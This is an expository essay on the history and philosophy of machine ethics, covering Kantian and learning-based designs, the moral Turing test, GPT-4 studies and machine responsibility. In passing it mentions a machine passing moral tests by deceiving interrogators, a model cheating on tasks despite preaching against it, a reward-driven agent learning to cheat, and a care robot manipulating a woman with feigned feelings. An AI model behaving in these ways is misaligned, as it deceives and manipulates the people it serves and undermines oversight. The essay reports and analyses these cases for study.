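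Allen, Wallach and Smit ask how an ethical theory that nobody can write as a computer program could provide enough guidance for people, who also have limited time and information. The question is fair, and it weakens the argument that utilitarianism is unsuitable for machines in particular, because a conscientious person cannot calculate every consequence either.

### Can a computer state its own maxim?

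Kant's categorical imperative seems to require less arithmetic. Powers, in *Machines and Moral Reasoning*, considers how a computer might process it. On a common reading, an agent has to go through three steps:

1. State the maxim of the action, which includes what the agent will do, in what circumstances and for what purpose.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone acts on that maxim.
3. Check whether the agent could still achieve its purpose in that world, and could still want to live there.

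The program that refuses the purchase could describe its refusal in several ways:

| Maxim | If every card company acted on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse purchases that look like fraud, to prevent theft. | Travellers have more trouble, but cards remain useful and thieves get less. | Permitted |
| Refuse any purchase when this saves us money, to increase our profit. | Nobody relies on cards any more, so the companies lose their profit. | Forbidden |
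| Refuse fuel to Texans near the Pacific on Tuesdays when this saves us money, to increase our profit. | Hardly anyone notices. | Permitted |

All three maxims fit the same refusal. The last one passes only because it is so narrow that very little would change if everyone followed it, and an agent could excuse almost any act by adding enough detail of this sort. Kant's followers reply that the test applies to the maxim the agent is really acting on. If the company's motive is profit, mentioning Tuesdays does not change it.

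The reply makes the programmer's task harder, because the program now needs information about its own motives. The card program may contain only a score for each purchase and an instruction to refuse any purchase that scores above a certain number. The purpose, whether preventing theft or increasing profit, exists only in the minds of the people who chose the number. They could add a line that gives the purpose as preventing theft, but the program would then pass Kant's test even if they had chosen the number to increase profit.

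The program also has to predict how millions of customers and companies would behave in the imagined world. Kant did not think that results make an act right, but a program applying his test needs a forecast about as ambitious as a utilitarian program's. Gert's test, which Gips preferred, has the same weakness. A more specific rule, such as never refusing a purchase without contacting the owner, is much easier for a program to apply, but someone else must have chosen a good rule.

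### Learning, evolution and games

Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered machines that acquire good conduct without calculating it from a theory. Allen and his later co-authors named the two approaches *top-down* and *bottom-up*, the terms most writers now use. The best-known source is a 2005 article by Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach, *Artificial Morality*, which shares its title with Danielson's book. According to a review of Wallach and Allen's later book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a top-down approach programs an ethical theory directly into a robot, while a bottom-up approach uses machine learning or artificial evolution.

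A card program could learn from complaints, becoming slightly more likely to approve similar purchases each time a customer complains about a refusal. It would adapt to situations that no programmer had foreseen, without anyone having to define harm. But customers who do not speak the company's language may complain less often, and the program would learn that refusing them causes no trouble. Its engineers might not notice because, as Allen points out, it is often unclear why a complex system that has learned its behaviour reached a particular result.

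Children also learn morality by correction, and Allen, Wallach and Smit think a similar method might be the most practical one for machines. They add that it is unreliable even for raising moral people. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* (2020) proposes using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and repeats those that earn a reward. It describes a simple simulated grid world in which an agent learns to balance profit against fair dealing. Someone still has to decide how large the reward for fairness should be. If a fair deal earns 5 points and cheating brings in 6 points of profit, the agent will learn to cheat.

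Evolving moral programs also requires a standard of success. In the game-theoretic models of Axelrod and Danielson, programs that score well survive, so a designer does not have to say which of them are moral. But these games leave out most of what makes moral decisions hard. To apply a strategy from one of these games, the card program would first have to work out whether refusing a stranger's purchase counts as cooperating or defecting, and with whom. High scores are also a poor guide to morality. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, for example, exploited players who trusted it. A designer who selects for moral conduct instead has to define it, which is the problem evolution was supposed to avoid.

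Allen's work on animals later made him more hopeful about this approach. Some animals share food or groom each other without immediate repayment, and he suggests that they build up something like trust over time. People go further and often trust complete strangers, usually without regretting it. He concludes that an ethical robot has to be "pro-social, but not foolishly so", which is roughly what Danielson intended his conditional players to be.

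By 2010 Allen favoured a hybrid of the two approaches. A robot would first learn sound reactions, because it often has no time to calculate. Rules alone would be too rigid, since a rule against borrowing tools without asking should give way in some emergencies. After acting, the robot would compare the outcome with general principles and retrain its reactions if it had done harm. A card program of this kind would refuse a suspicious purchase in a fraction of a second, learn the next day that it had stranded an honest customer, and become less likely to do so again.

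Allen contrasts this with the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for military robots, which checks an action immediately before the robot carries it out. Allen's idea is closer to Arkin's "ethical adaptor", which updates the robot's constraints after a violation. But Arkin treats the rules of war as known and fixed, while Allen wants the machine to be able to revise its principles as well. He admits that this is very hard and may be where the project becomes science fiction. It is also the least safe part of the design, because the machine may make its principles worse.

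### What Allen, Varner and Zinser concluded

Allen, Varner and Zinser argued that a machine that behaves like a person will sometimes behave immorally, which may be unacceptable, but that morally perfect behavior may be impossible to compute. They thought approaches based on a moral theory were safer in one respect, because these could provide an ideal standard for the machine's behavior. They did not choose one theory or present a program.

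They still thought the work was urgent, because a robot with enough freedom to be useful can also do harm. They wrote that building machines intelligent enough to assess their effects on people and other sentient beings, and to act accordingly, might be the most important task AI designers face.

The conclusion seems right about machines with wide freedom of action, but it is too pessimistic about narrow ones. Weld and Etzioni's softbot could check whether a file was on tape without predicting every consequence of its actions. Allen later accounted for such cases by distinguishing *operational morality* from *functional morality*. In the first, designers anticipate the situations a machine will meet and decide in advance what it should do; in the second, the machine itself detects what matters morally and chooses accordingly. He does not consider the distinction sharp. The computational problems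 of the 2000 paper mostly concern functional morality, and Allen remained cautious about solving them. Allen (2011) wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* that "friendly" AI would require considerable scientific progress on several fronts.

### Objections to the moral Turing test

The moral Turing test attracted more attention than the rest of the paper, although Allen and his co-authors had pointed out its faults themselves. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test*, a later attempt to implement the test, credits them with starting the debate and treats imitation as the core of their test. Imitation was central to the original version, but the comparative version dropped it so that a machine could be better than people.

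Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued against any such test in 2016. They thought a machine might pass by deceiving the interrogator or by reaching acceptable answers through poor reasoning. A test based on human conduct also gives designers no reason to make a machine behave better than people, even when it could. They recommended verification instead, which means designing the machine's reasoning so that people can inspect it and reliably predict what the machine will do.

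The point about deception is strong, because a conversation tests knowledge of morality much better than willingness to act on it. A psychopath may know exactly what decent people say about cruelty and be able to repeat it convincingly. But an honest machine might fail because it defends an unpopular view and the interrogator takes this as a sign that something is missing.

Verification has limits too. Gordon's model checker could prove that an agent's plan never deletes a user's file because somebody had stated that property exactly. Nobody can state "acts morally" that exactly, which was one of the obstacles described in the 2000 paper. Verification is also difficult when a machine has learned its behaviour and nobody can follow its reasoning. A builder might sensibly verify the few properties that can be stated exactly and test the machine's behaviour for the rest.

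In *The Moral Turing Test*, the philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn argues that passing the test is sufficient to show that an AI acts morally. A machine that fails might also act morally, so an honest machine that fails because of its unpopular opinions is not a counterexample. A psychopath who passes is still a counterexample, unless the test includes conduct as well as conversation. Diane Proudfoot criticised the idea in 2024 by contrasting it with Turing's own test, and Bohn published a reply in 2025.

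A defender could add that we have no better evidence about one another, since we call people moral because of what they say and do over many years and never inspect their reasoning directly. But we also know that other people have feelings and interests broadly like our own, so we can reasonably infer a good deal from their behaviour. The same behaviour is weaker evidence in a machine, because we cannot assume that it has such feelings and interests.

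*Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* raises the concern that the word "moral" could change as "smart" has if people apply it to whatever passes a test. People call a phone smart without meaning that it is thoughtful or wise, and those older ideas seem to have dropped out of computational accounts of thinking.

### How people judge moral answers by language models

The test was mainly a thought experiment for two decades, until large language models could discuss moral questions well enough to make it interesting. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) tried a modified moral Turing test on a representative sample of 299 adults in the United States. The participants read moral evaluations written by people and by OpenAI's GPT-4, rated their quality without knowing the source, and then had to say which ones a computer had written.

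In the first part, participants rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above the human reasoning on almost every measure, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. In the second part, they identified the source more often than expected by chance. GPT-4 therefore met the standard for passing the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggested that participants may have recognized GPT-4 because its reasoning seemed better than a person's, though they allowed for other explanations. Allen, Varner and Zinser had rejected indistinguishability as a criterion because a machine could be identifiable by seeming better than a person.

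Another possible explanation is style. If GPT-4's answers were more polished than the human ones, participants could have recognised them without comparing the moral reasoning, and might also have rated them higher for being well written. An experimenter could check this by having an editor rewrite every answer in the same plain style before participants read it.

The choice of human writers also matters, since most people have little practice in explaining their moral views on paper. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) used a stronger comparison, the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's. Because the columnist is a professional philosopher, poor writing on the human side is unlikely to explain the difference.

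Whether people agree with a moral judgment also depends on who they think wrote it. Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian and Stefano Palminteri (2024) asked 230 people to read responses to moral scenarios, guess whether an AI had written each one, and say whether they agreed with it. They preferred the language models' assessments overall, but were less likely to agree with a judgment if they thought an AI had written it. A comparative test that reveals the source would therefore put the machine at a disadvantage.

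These results are good evidence that people find the moral writing of language models persuasive, but much weaker evidence that the models' judgments are right, because the participants had no answer key and may have shared the models' mistakes. Aharoni and colleagues worried that people might accept harmful moral guidance uncritically because it seems so good. The experiments also compared pieces of moral writing, whereas the comparative test of 2000 required descriptions of actual deeds. A model that writes an excellent paragraph against cheating might still cheat when given a task and a way to do so, and only a record of its actions would show this.

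## Could a machine be held responsible for what it does?

The moral Turing test measures how well a machine behaves. When a machine behaves badly and somebody gets hurt, people also want to know whom to blame. Suppose a hospital doctor asks a program how to treat a woman with a severe infection. The program recommends a drug, the doctor prescribes it, and the woman dies because she has a rare heart condition that makes the drug dangerous. The doctor, the hospital and the programmers could all be at fault. Between 1974 and 2004, several philosophers and computer scientists considered whether the program itself could be at fault.

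### Versenyi on Plato and Kant

Laszlo Versenyi's "Can Robots Be Moral?" (1974), reprinted in Weckert's anthology *Computer Ethics* (2007), argues that if every descriptive word that applies to people, such as "intelligent" or "conscious", could also apply to robots, then so could every moral word that applies to people. Versenyi imagined robots with senses, built-in goals, logic and the ability to learn, and asked what two older moral theories would imply about them.

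On his reading of Plato, people have natural goals and necessarily do whatever they believe will achieve them. They go wrong only through ignorance, so virtue is a kind of knowledge. A robot can also have goals and knowledge, so it can be virtuous or vicious in Plato's sense. The hospital's program would be like a well-meaning doctor who did not know enough about hearts.

Kant requires an agent to be able to test its principles by asking whether everyone could follow them. Versenyi thought this test was easy to program because it is purely formal, though he did not consider how hard it is for a program to state its own principle. A robot that acted only on principles that passed would be morally perfect. To make it more like a person, a programmer could let it occasionally act on a principle that failed, perhaps at random. But if a random number made a program recommend the wrong drug and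 the patient died, the death would hardly be the program's fault.

Versenyi distinguished two senses in which a machine might be responsible: it may have the power to make decisions, or we may be able to blame it. Plato gave power to whoever was most competent, so he would have to let a machine govern us if it had the abilities of a philosopher-king. As for blame, Versenyi said Plato thought its only purpose was to correct future behaviour. Engineers could build a machine that responds to disapproval, and this might even be useful because they cannot foresee every situation it will meet. If doctors' complaints cause a medical program to ask about heart conditions from then on, blaming it has worked as well as reprimanding a junior doctor.

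This is convincing if the only purpose of blame is correction. But the woman's family may think that whoever caused her death *deserves* blame, even if that person has retired and will never treat another patient. Changing a few numbers in the program would prevent the next death but would not address their complaint. Versenyi's Kantian robot might deserve blame, since it shares our capacity to reason about what we ought to do, but the hospital's program lacks that capacity.

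### Four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of the word, four of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies to computers. They give different answers in the hospital case:

| Sense | What it means | Does it fit the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Having duties that come with a job | Loosely, since its job is to recommend treatments |
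| Causal | Having helped to bring about the result | Yes, if the doctor would otherwise have chosen another drug |
| Liability | Owing compensation or facing punishment under the law | Only if the law allows it and there is money to pay with |
| Capacity | Being able to understand norms, reason about them and act accordingly | Disputed |

Most of the argument before 2005 was about whether machines had the capacities that responsibility requires. The philosopher John Snapper (1985) considered programs that work exactly as their designers intended and still make mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a computer could choose deliberately but could not have the right attitude towards its choice, such as regret. Following Aristotle, he concluded that the computer's choices were not voluntary and that it was not morally responsible for them.

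### Did HAL commit murder?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett did not think that guilt requires feelings. His *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997) considers HAL, the computer that kills members of its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. English and American law requires a murderer to have a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, which can consist of certain purposes and beliefs. A killer who feels nothing is no less guilty. Snapper could answer that such a killer, unlike a computer, is the kind of being that can feel regret, but he would then have to explain why that capacity matters if the killer never feels any.

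Dennett's real example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of their 1996 match. Dennett called it an *intentional system*, meaning that we can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming it acts rationally on them. Because Deep Blue's designers did not find the winning moves, he credited Deep Blue with the win, just as we credit Kasparov and not his teachers when Kasparov wins.

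Dennett did not think a chess computer could bear full moral responsibility, since it has no opportunity to do anything wrong and cannot even cheat. To be open to blame, he thought, a machine would need to perceive the wider world, know a good deal about human life, and have what he called higher-order intentionality, which includes beliefs about its own beliefs.

The last requirement matters in practice in the hospital. A simple program might represent only that a drug suits an infection. A more sophisticated one could also represent that the studies behind this conclusion left out people with heart disease, and could warn the doctor. If a program could do both, understood what was at stake and still gave no warning, it would begin to make sense to charge it with negligence.

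Dennett then considered whether HAL had an excuse, such as insanity, brainwashing or duress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who takes these excuses seriously is already treating HAL as something that could be guilty.

William Bechtel had reached a similar conclusion in 1985. He used a modified version of Dennett's account of intentional systems to argue that a computer could have intentions and therefore be responsible for its decisions. He held that people would still be responsible for preparing the computer to take responsibility. In the hospital case, a program with intentions could be to blame for recommending the drug, and its makers for releasing it before it was ready.

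### Friedman and Kahn's argument

In "Human Agency and Responsible Computing", Friedman and Kahn (1992) argued that responsibility belongs only to people. Their argument has three premises:

1. Only something with intentionality can be a moral agent. Here this means being able to have beliefs, desires, understanding and intentions.
2. People's intentions really do cause some of their actions.
3. A computer, as we can conceive of it today, cannot have intentionality.

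It follows that people can be morally responsible for what happens when they use a computer, and that the computer cannot.

Friedman and Kahn defended the first premise with two cases in which a boulder kills a hiker. In the first, the ground shifts and the boulder falls. In the second, someone who wants the hiker dead pushes it. The boulder does the same damage both times, but someone is morally responsible only in the second case. The cases show that intention can make the difference between an accident and a murder, but they show less clearly that responsibility always requires an intention to harm. The doctor who forgot to ask about the woman's heart had no such intention, but we might still blame him. Friedman and Kahn can reply that he was at least capable of having intentions, unlike the ground.

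They admitted that they could not prove the second premise to a determined sceptic. But rejecting it means giving up the distinction between accidental and intended harm, and they saw no positive evidence to justify that.

The third premise is the controversial one. Friedman and Kahn relied on Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but has a book of rules for matching Chinese symbols with other symbols. He can give good answers to questions in Chinese without understanding any of them. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position because it only manipulates symbols. Dennett rejected this conclusion and held that the right sort of organisation and behaviour is enough for having beliefs. He agreed with Friedman and Kahn that an agent needs intentionality to be responsible, but disagreed with them about what it takes to have it.

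Friedman and Kahn's practical advice does not depend on the third premise. They warned that a computer system can reduce its users to mechanical roles, so that users no longer feel responsible for what they do with it. They also warned that a system can imitate a person so well that its users treat it as responsible. They described an experiment that simulated a failure at a nuclear power plant. The operators had been taught about the limits of the expert system helping them, but they still expected it to know about cooling system faults that nobody had reported to it.

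The doctor could easily make the same mistake. A competent colleague would have asked about the woman's heart before suggesting the drug, so when the program suggests it without asking, the doctor may assume that her heart does not matter. Friedman and Kahn preferred systems that recommend an action and leave the choice to a person, with an interface that does not imitate a person. Here, the program could list the conditions it had not checked, which would be a sensible precaution even if Dennett is right about beliefs.

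### Can there be a moral agent that nobody can blame?

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", separated agency from responsibility. They called something an agent if it meets three conditions:

- **Interactivity:** it and its surroundings can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its own state without an outside stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

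An agent is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. The definition does not require beliefs, feelings or free will. A program that waits for questions and answers them from a fixed table is not an agent in this sense, but one that searches a hospital's records by itself and revises its recommendations as patients recover or die could be a moral agent.

Whether something meets the conditions also depends on the set of features an observer takes into account, which Floridi and Sanders called the level of abstraction. A doctor who sees only the program's recommendations will find that it adapts, but an engineer who can see all its code may find only fixed instructions for updating a table of numbers.

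Floridi and Sanders held that such a program can be *accountable* for a death without being *responsible* for it. It is accountable because it was a source of the harm, so people may correct it, disconnect it or delete it. They reserved praise and blame for responsible agents, such as people. On this view, investigators can discuss what the program did wrong before they have decided which person was at fault.

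The definition may be too broad. A population of bacteria reacts to its surroundings, changes without outside prompting, and evolves resistance to the hospital's drugs. It seems to meet the three conditions, and it harms people, but hardly anyone would call it a moral agent. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), John Sullins agreed that a robot need not be a person to be a moral agent, but he proposed stricter conditions. One was that we can explain the robot's behaviour only by ascribing to it some predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm. That would exclude the bacteria and probably the hospital's program.

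### What would the program have to understand?

Bernd Stahl, of De Montfort University, was less willing to call computers moral agents. In *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), he argued that an agent needs information to make a moral judgment, and that information is data with meaning. Computers process data, but he thought they had no access to its meaning.

Stahl's example is a man who pushes an old lady off the pavement into the road. Whether this was wrong depends on whether he wanted a lorry to hit her, whether a reckless skater was coming, or whether she had asked him to. It might also matter whether a bird had startled him. The situation involves endlessly many facts, and Stahl thought no algorithm could determine in advance which are relevant. People can tell because they grew up among other people and learned what such situations mean.

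The woman's medical file raises the same problem. It might record that she fainted at a wedding in 1994, which could have been an early sign of the heart condition or a reaction to a hot room. A doctor who has been to weddings may know what to ask her to find out which it was.

Stahl thought a computer would probably need a body, emotions and the ability to learn among other people before it could understand such things. Dennett also expected a machine like HAL to need something like a childhood, but only for practical reasons. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), a reprint of his chapter, he adds that once one machine had learned enough, engineers could make thousands of copies of it. He argues that in principle they could even write the same information by hand, and the result would deserve the same moral standing.

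Stahl thought computers were unlikely to pass the moral Turing test any time soon, though he did not claim that they could never understand meaning. GPT-4's high ratings twenty years later could mean that such a program understands more than Stahl expected, or that good answers about morality require less understanding than he supposed.

Floridi and Sanders described moral agents that are not responsible. Stahl also separated agency from responsibility, but he allowed that there may be good reasons to hold computers responsible even if they are not moral agents, for instance because nobody can trace what a machine did back to particular people.

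### Is the program more like a book or a child?

In *Just Another Artifact* (1998), Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime, then at the University of Edinburgh, argued that much of this discussion came from a psychological mistake. People feel obligations towards whatever they identify with, usually beginning with their families. Bryson and Kime explained that people have long regarded language, mathematics and reasoning as what separates them from animals, so a machine that seems to have these abilities looks like one of us, although it may have none of our emotions or desires. A chess computer, for example, can beat most people without having any representation of power or of human society.

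They thought that identifying with machines in this way leads people to fear that machines will seize power, and to overvalue them when weighing obligations. They argued that the real danger, as with factories and weapons, is that the people in charge will be careless or malicious. Computers should get the respect we owe to books and works of art, and people should check them as carefully as any other equipment on which lives depend. On this view, the program that recommended the drug is like a medical textbook with a dangerous misprint. We would withdraw the book and question its author, its publisher and perhaps the doctor who relied on it.

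Bryson and Kime also wrote that responsibility is a role society assigns, so we are responsible for what we do if society considers us responsible. This weakens their case a little, because society could also assign the role to a program, and they would have to argue that this would be unwise rather than impossible. They have a good argument for that, since blaming the textbook would distract everyone from the publisher.

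In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall accepted that the designer or operator had until then been responsible for a machine's actions, as with an ordinary tool. But he predicted machines whose behaviour would emerge from decisions by many people, and eventually by other machines, so that nobody could entirely foresee it. He compared them to a government, where an official may only have to recognise that a case fits a rule, and the rule then determines what happens. A doctor who enters symptoms into a machine and signs whatever it produces is in much the same position.

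Hall suggested that moral agency might come in degrees, as it does with children, who acquire more duties as they grow up. A program might then be partly responsible for a death. He also thought we have a duty to give machines consciences where we can, since it would be stupid to build powerful machines without them.

The comparison with children is helpful, but it still leaves the adults responsible. We excuse a six-year-old for leaving a gate open because the child did not understand the danger, and then we ask why a parent was not watching. Likewise, if the hospital's program bears only a little of the responsibility because it understands little, somebody else should have been watching it closely.

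### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes there is nobody else. His article "The Responsibility Gap" concerns machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns while in use can change the rules by which it acts.
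3. For some of these machines, neither the maker nor the operator can then predict or control the behaviour well enough.
4. In those cases neither of them is responsible, and the machine cannot take their place.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up machines that learn or accept that our usual ways of assigning responsibility will not cover them. Versenyi had noticed the underlying problem thirty years earlier, writing that robots that learn from experience may acquire skills that we never taught them and do not know about.

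Suppose the hospital's program adjusts its recommendations after every patient. When it was first installed, it would have suggested a safe drug for the woman. Since then, 900 patients with healthy hearts have recovered quickly on the other drug, and the program now tends to recommend that one. The programmers never wrote that tendency into the program, and the doctor could not see it.

This differs from what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands, in which one of the dozens of people who worked on a program made a fatal mistake, but it may be hard to find out who. Matthias described cases in which everybody may have done their job properly. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, uses the term more broadly, for the difficulty of making a clear case against either the institutions that use such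 systems or their developers.

The main reply is that people can close the gap by deciding in advance who will be responsible, and by designing the program and the hospital's procedures to fit that decision. The programmers could not predict this particular recommendation, but they could predict that a program that keeps learning would eventually make recommendations nobody had checked, and they controlled whether to release it. Similarly, we hold the owner of a dangerous dog responsible for a bite even if the owner did not know whom it would bite.

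Several earlier proposals show how this could work. Kimberly Cass, writing about expert systems in 1996, assigned duties according to what each person could be expected to know. The specialist whose knowledge went into the program should state its limits. A doctor who uses it can assess the advice critically, while a user without medical training has to rely on the program's explanations. If the hospital requires its doctors to follow the advice even when they disagree, they no longer act voluntarily and bear less responsibility. Arthur Kuflik (1999) distinguished between overriding a computer in a single case and reviewing its performance periodically. Periodic review might have saved the woman, since a monthly check could have revealed that the program's preferences had changed. The hospital could also require a named person to approve anything the program learns before the program uses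 it.

The law can require compensation without finding anyone at fault. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for consumer software and for software with a large effect on people, which would make producers pay for harm whether or not they were negligent. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Snapper proposed something like malpractice insurance for computers, so that courts could hold them liable in civil cases. Suppose that 200 hospitals use the program, that it causes four deaths a year, and that each death costs £500,000 in compensation. The insurer has to collect at least £2 million a year, or £10,000 from each hospital. A version that causes half as many deaths would save each hospital £5,000 a year, so hospitals would have a reason to demand one.

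These arrangements deal well with payment and prevention, but there may still be nobody who deserves blame. If the programmers warned the hospital, the hospital reviewed the program every month and the doctor checked everything he reasonably could, the woman's family may receive compensation and still have nobody to accuse. People accept this when lightning kills someone, but they may find it harder to accept when the cause of death was a program's advice.

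### What would the full record settle?

Suppose investigators publish the program's code, everything it learned from and every recommendation it made. Some of these disagreements would then disappear, while others would remain:

| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Can the program detect that its own conclusions are unreliable? | Examining the program |
| Could its makers have foreseen the recommendation? | The record of its design and learning |
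| Does it have beliefs and intentions? | Partly the same facts, but Dennett and Searle also disagree about what having a belief is |
| Is it a moral agent? | Largely a choice of definition |
| Does anyone deserve blame beyond what would correct them? | Moral argument about what blame is for |
| Who should pay? | A decision by lawmakers |

The fourth question has caused the most confusion. Friedman and Kahn could accept everything Floridi and Sanders say about how the program interacts, changes and causes harm. They would still refuse to call it a moral agent, because they reserve the term for things with intentions.

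In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) argues that whether computers can be moral agents depends on whether they can have the right kind of intentional states. In his view, giving them important jobs does not make them moral agents, and neither does the resemblance of their abilities to human autonomy and responsibility.

The philosopher Peter Manicas objected in 1966 to treating such disputes as merely linguistic. He imagined an artificial woman called Rhoda, so like a person that we would agree she thinks. He wrote that we would still have to decide whether to admit her to the moral community, and that someone could accept that she thinks but refuse to admit her.

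The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who assume only one party can be responsible have no reason to look further once they have blamed the computer. If the hospital's report names the program as the responsible agent, perhaps nobody will ask who decided to let it keep learning without a review.

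## Why did no field form before 2005?

By 2004 there were at least a dozen serious works on how a machine might behave ethically, but their authors rarely mentioned one another. A research field needs a name that helps people find each other's work, regular meetings, a habit of building on earlier results, and a shared task on which people can compare their results. Computer chess had all of these by the early 1970s. From 1970 programmers met at a yearly tournament to see whose program played best. Those who lost could study the winner's methods and return the next year.

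Researchers had no common name for the subject. Gips wrote about ethical robots, Danielson about artificial morality, and Allen, Varner and Zinser about artificial moral agents, while Waldrop's term "machine ethics" had not caught on. Anyone who searched a library for one of these phrases would probably have missed work that used the others.

### Who cited whom?

Reference lists are the best evidence of how little the authors used one another's work. Good cited McCulloch in 1982, thirty years after McCulloch's talk. Gips listed eleven works in 1991, but only three were about ethical machines: Asimov's story "Runaround" and the two other papers on ethics at Gips's own workshop. The rest were mostly philosophy, plus a collection of readings on computer ethics.

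Two later lists come from Hall's *Ethics for Machines*, written around 2000, and Danielson's encyclopedia article *Artificial Morality*. This table shows which of eight works on the subject each author cited, with a dash where the work was his own or did not yet exist:

| Work | Gips | Hall | Danielson |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCulloch (1952) | No | No | Yes |
| Good (1982) | No | No | No |
| LaChat (1986) | No | No | No |
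| Waldrop (1987) | No | No | No |
| Gips (1991) | – | Yes | No |
| Danielson (1992) | – | No | – |
| Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) | – | Yes | Yes |
| Hall (around 2000) | – | – | No |

The three authors made four of the 18 citations they could have made to these works. This count is only a rough guide, because we know in hindsight which works to look for, an encyclopedia article has room for few references, and people read things they don't cite. But Hall was not short of space. His list has about fifty entries, including an essay Good wrote in 1962 on the social implications of AI, but not Good's chapter on ethical machines.

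When authors in this period did cite related work, they seem to have found it through a meeting, a book or a website. Gips cited people who spoke at the same workshop. Hall cited *Android epistemology* and three of its chapters, by Gips, Khan and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, so he probably found all three there. He also listed the paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser as forthcoming and gave the address of Allen's web page, where he could read it before the journal printed it. Danielson cited McCulloch's talk from a 1965 collection of McCulloch's essays, which was easier to find than a 1956 issue of *Acta Biotheoretica*.

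Researchers did build on one another's work in narrower areas. Gordon, and later Pynadath and Tambe, presented their methods as answers to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. Danielson started from Gauthier and Axelrod, and other philosophers criticised his results in detail. Axelrod's contestants even had a common task and a second tournament. But these exchanges took place within software-agent research and game theory, and researchers in one area had little reason to follow the other. We therefore need to explain why people who worked on the conduct of machines did not see themselves as sharing a subject.

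### Were the machines too limited?

Michael Anderson, one of the founders of the later field, gives a version of this explanation in *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021). He recalls that when he and Susan Leigh Anderson conceived of machine ethics, around 2000, most people considered it science fiction and expected it to remain so. He thinks they underestimated how soon autonomous machines would arrive and did not see that even ordinary behaviour can raise ethical concerns. His recollection is evidence that people held this belief, but he had to argue against it and may remember it as more widespread than it was.

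The sceptics had a reasonable case. Hall wrote in a later article, also called *Ethics for Machines*, that existing AI programs have only "artificial skills". A person has to learn to play chess, but programmers did that part for a chess program, so they are to blame for anything it does wrong. Even Anderson and Anderson describe the cash machine as needing no ethical reasoning of its own. It can harm a customer by giving his money to somebody else, but engineers can anticipate everything it might do and build in safeguards. If most machines are like this, a separate ethics for machines adds little to good engineering.

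However, even a very simple machine can behave badly in ways its designers overlook. Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a small mobile robot that does little except set and give reminders. It asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, tells her to show it the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the medication's importance. A relative watches over the Internet, apparently without her knowledge. The robot promises to tell her when her favourite programme is on, but she has guests when it does, and she sends it away. It answers, "You don't love me anymore." The designers had therefore already decided how far a machine may nag a competent adult, who may watch her, and whether the machine may pretend to have feelings.

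The timing also fits this explanation poorly. In *Extending Artificial Agency to Incorporate Ethics-oriented Social Interaction*, published as the field was starting, Arnellos, Spyrou and Darzentas (2004) still considered AI far from producing a truly autonomous agent. The founders didn't need new technology for their first program, which only multiplied, added and compared numbers, as computers could already do when McCulloch gave his talk.

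The change was in what people could see machines do. Robotic vacuum cleaners were on sale in the United States from 2002, and in October 2005 a driverless car completed a 132-mile desert course in a race organised by the US military. Such machines probably made the subject easier to take seriously, but this is an inference, and Anderson complains that people did not take it seriously even then.

### Did the AI winter stop it?

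AI lost money and prestige in the late 1980s. Companies that had bought expert systems were disappointed, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and the US military's research agency cut its AI spending. Waldrop published his call for machine ethics in 1987, when AI researchers who had to defend their budgets would probably not have started work on the subject.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody involved seems to have offered it, and it covers only part of the period. It cannot account for the thirty years between McCulloch's talk and Good's chapter, which included some prosperous times for AI. The downturn also didn't stop people from writing on the subject. Gips, Danielson, Clarke, and Weld and Etzioni all published between 1991 and 1994, and more work appeared in those years than in any earlier period of the same length. Most of this work also cost little, with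 Danielson needing only an ordinary computer and Gips only a library.

Lack of money may have affected meetings more than papers, because somebody has to pay for travel and printing. The US National Science Foundation partly funded the Andersons' work around the 2005 symposium. There is no sign that anyone applied for such a grant in 1988 and was refused.

### Why did AI and law succeed?

AI and law is a useful comparison because its researchers used similar technology at about the same time. They wanted programs that could apply legal rules or argue from precedents. The first International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law was held in Boston in 1987, the year of Waldrop's article and of the collapse in the market for AI computers. The conference was then held every two years, with the tenth in 2005. The journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* began in 1992.

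Machine ethics overlapped with AI and law. Ashley used the same approach for Truth-Teller as for his program that argued about legal cases. Machine ethics had no journal of its own, and Philipps's review of Danielson's *Artificial Morality* appeared in the new AI and law journal.

The legal programs were no more autonomous than Truth-Teller and came from the same discouraged discipline, yet a field formed around them. Limited machines and scarce money were therefore not enough to prevent a field from forming.

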